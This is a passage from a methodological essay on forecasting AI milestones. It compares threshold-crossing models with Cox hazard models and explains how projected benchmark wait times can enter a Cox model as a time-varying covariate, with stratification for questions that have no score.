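The threshold model is usually the better choice for a milestone that is a year or two away on a benchmark people still run. It can produce a forecast before any milestone has been reached, whereas the Cox model can't be estimated until some have. Its advantage shrinks for more distant milestones, because the effect of an error in the drift grows in proportion to the time remaining.

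Many of the milestones people care about most have no score that tracks progress. For example, no percentage measures progress towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even where a test exists, it may show no trend yet. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A threshold model cannot extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero, but a forecaster can still give a date, and researchers can later use a Cox model to check whether such dates put milestones in the right order.

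Both approaches can miss an acceleration, because the threshold model assumes that the drift will continue and a Cox forecast needs a similar assumption about the baseline. Human forecasters can allow for an acceleration that is not yet in the data.

### Putting a score into a Cox model

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the two, because a score can enter a Cox model as a time-varying covariate. Raw scores on different benchmarks are not comparable, but the projected wait is. This is the distance left divided by the recent yearly gain. Let zᵢ(t) be its base-2 logarithm, and xᵢ the logarithm of the forecast median, as before. The hazard becomes

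hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βxᵢ + γzᵢ(t))

Of the two questions with an 80-point target, the one at 76 points has a projected wait of 0.29 years and the one at 8 points has a projected wait of 5.1 years. If each doubling of the projected wait halves the hazard, the first question has 18 times the hazard of the second, even when their forecasts are identical.

Including the score changes the meaning of the coefficient β, which then measures what the forecasts add to the trend in the scores. A value near zero would suggest that forecasters knew little beyond what anyone could extrapolate from that trend. Including the score also helps with informative withdrawals.

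The score must be measured before the event, for example three months earlier. On the day a model reaches the target, the distance left is zero by definition, so a covariate measured then would predict every event perfectly. When a benchmark's recent scores have not improved, the projected wait has no finite value, so the analyst has to set a maximum.

Forecasting beyond the cut-off is harder because it requires future scores as well as a future baseline. A joint model can supply the scores. *Joint Modeling of Multiple Longitudinal Biomarkers and Survival Outcomes via Threshold Regression* (2025) combines repeated medical readings with a threshold-crossing model in which the starting level and drift depend on each patient's characteristics. For AI milestones, the drift could depend partly on the human forecast.

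Questions without a score, such as those about proofs, need separate treatment. One option is a stratified Cox model, which gives scored and unscored questions their own baseline hazards and compares each milestone only with others in its group. The two groups can share β, so both groups would help estimate how well forecasters rank milestones, but only the benchmark questions would determine γ.
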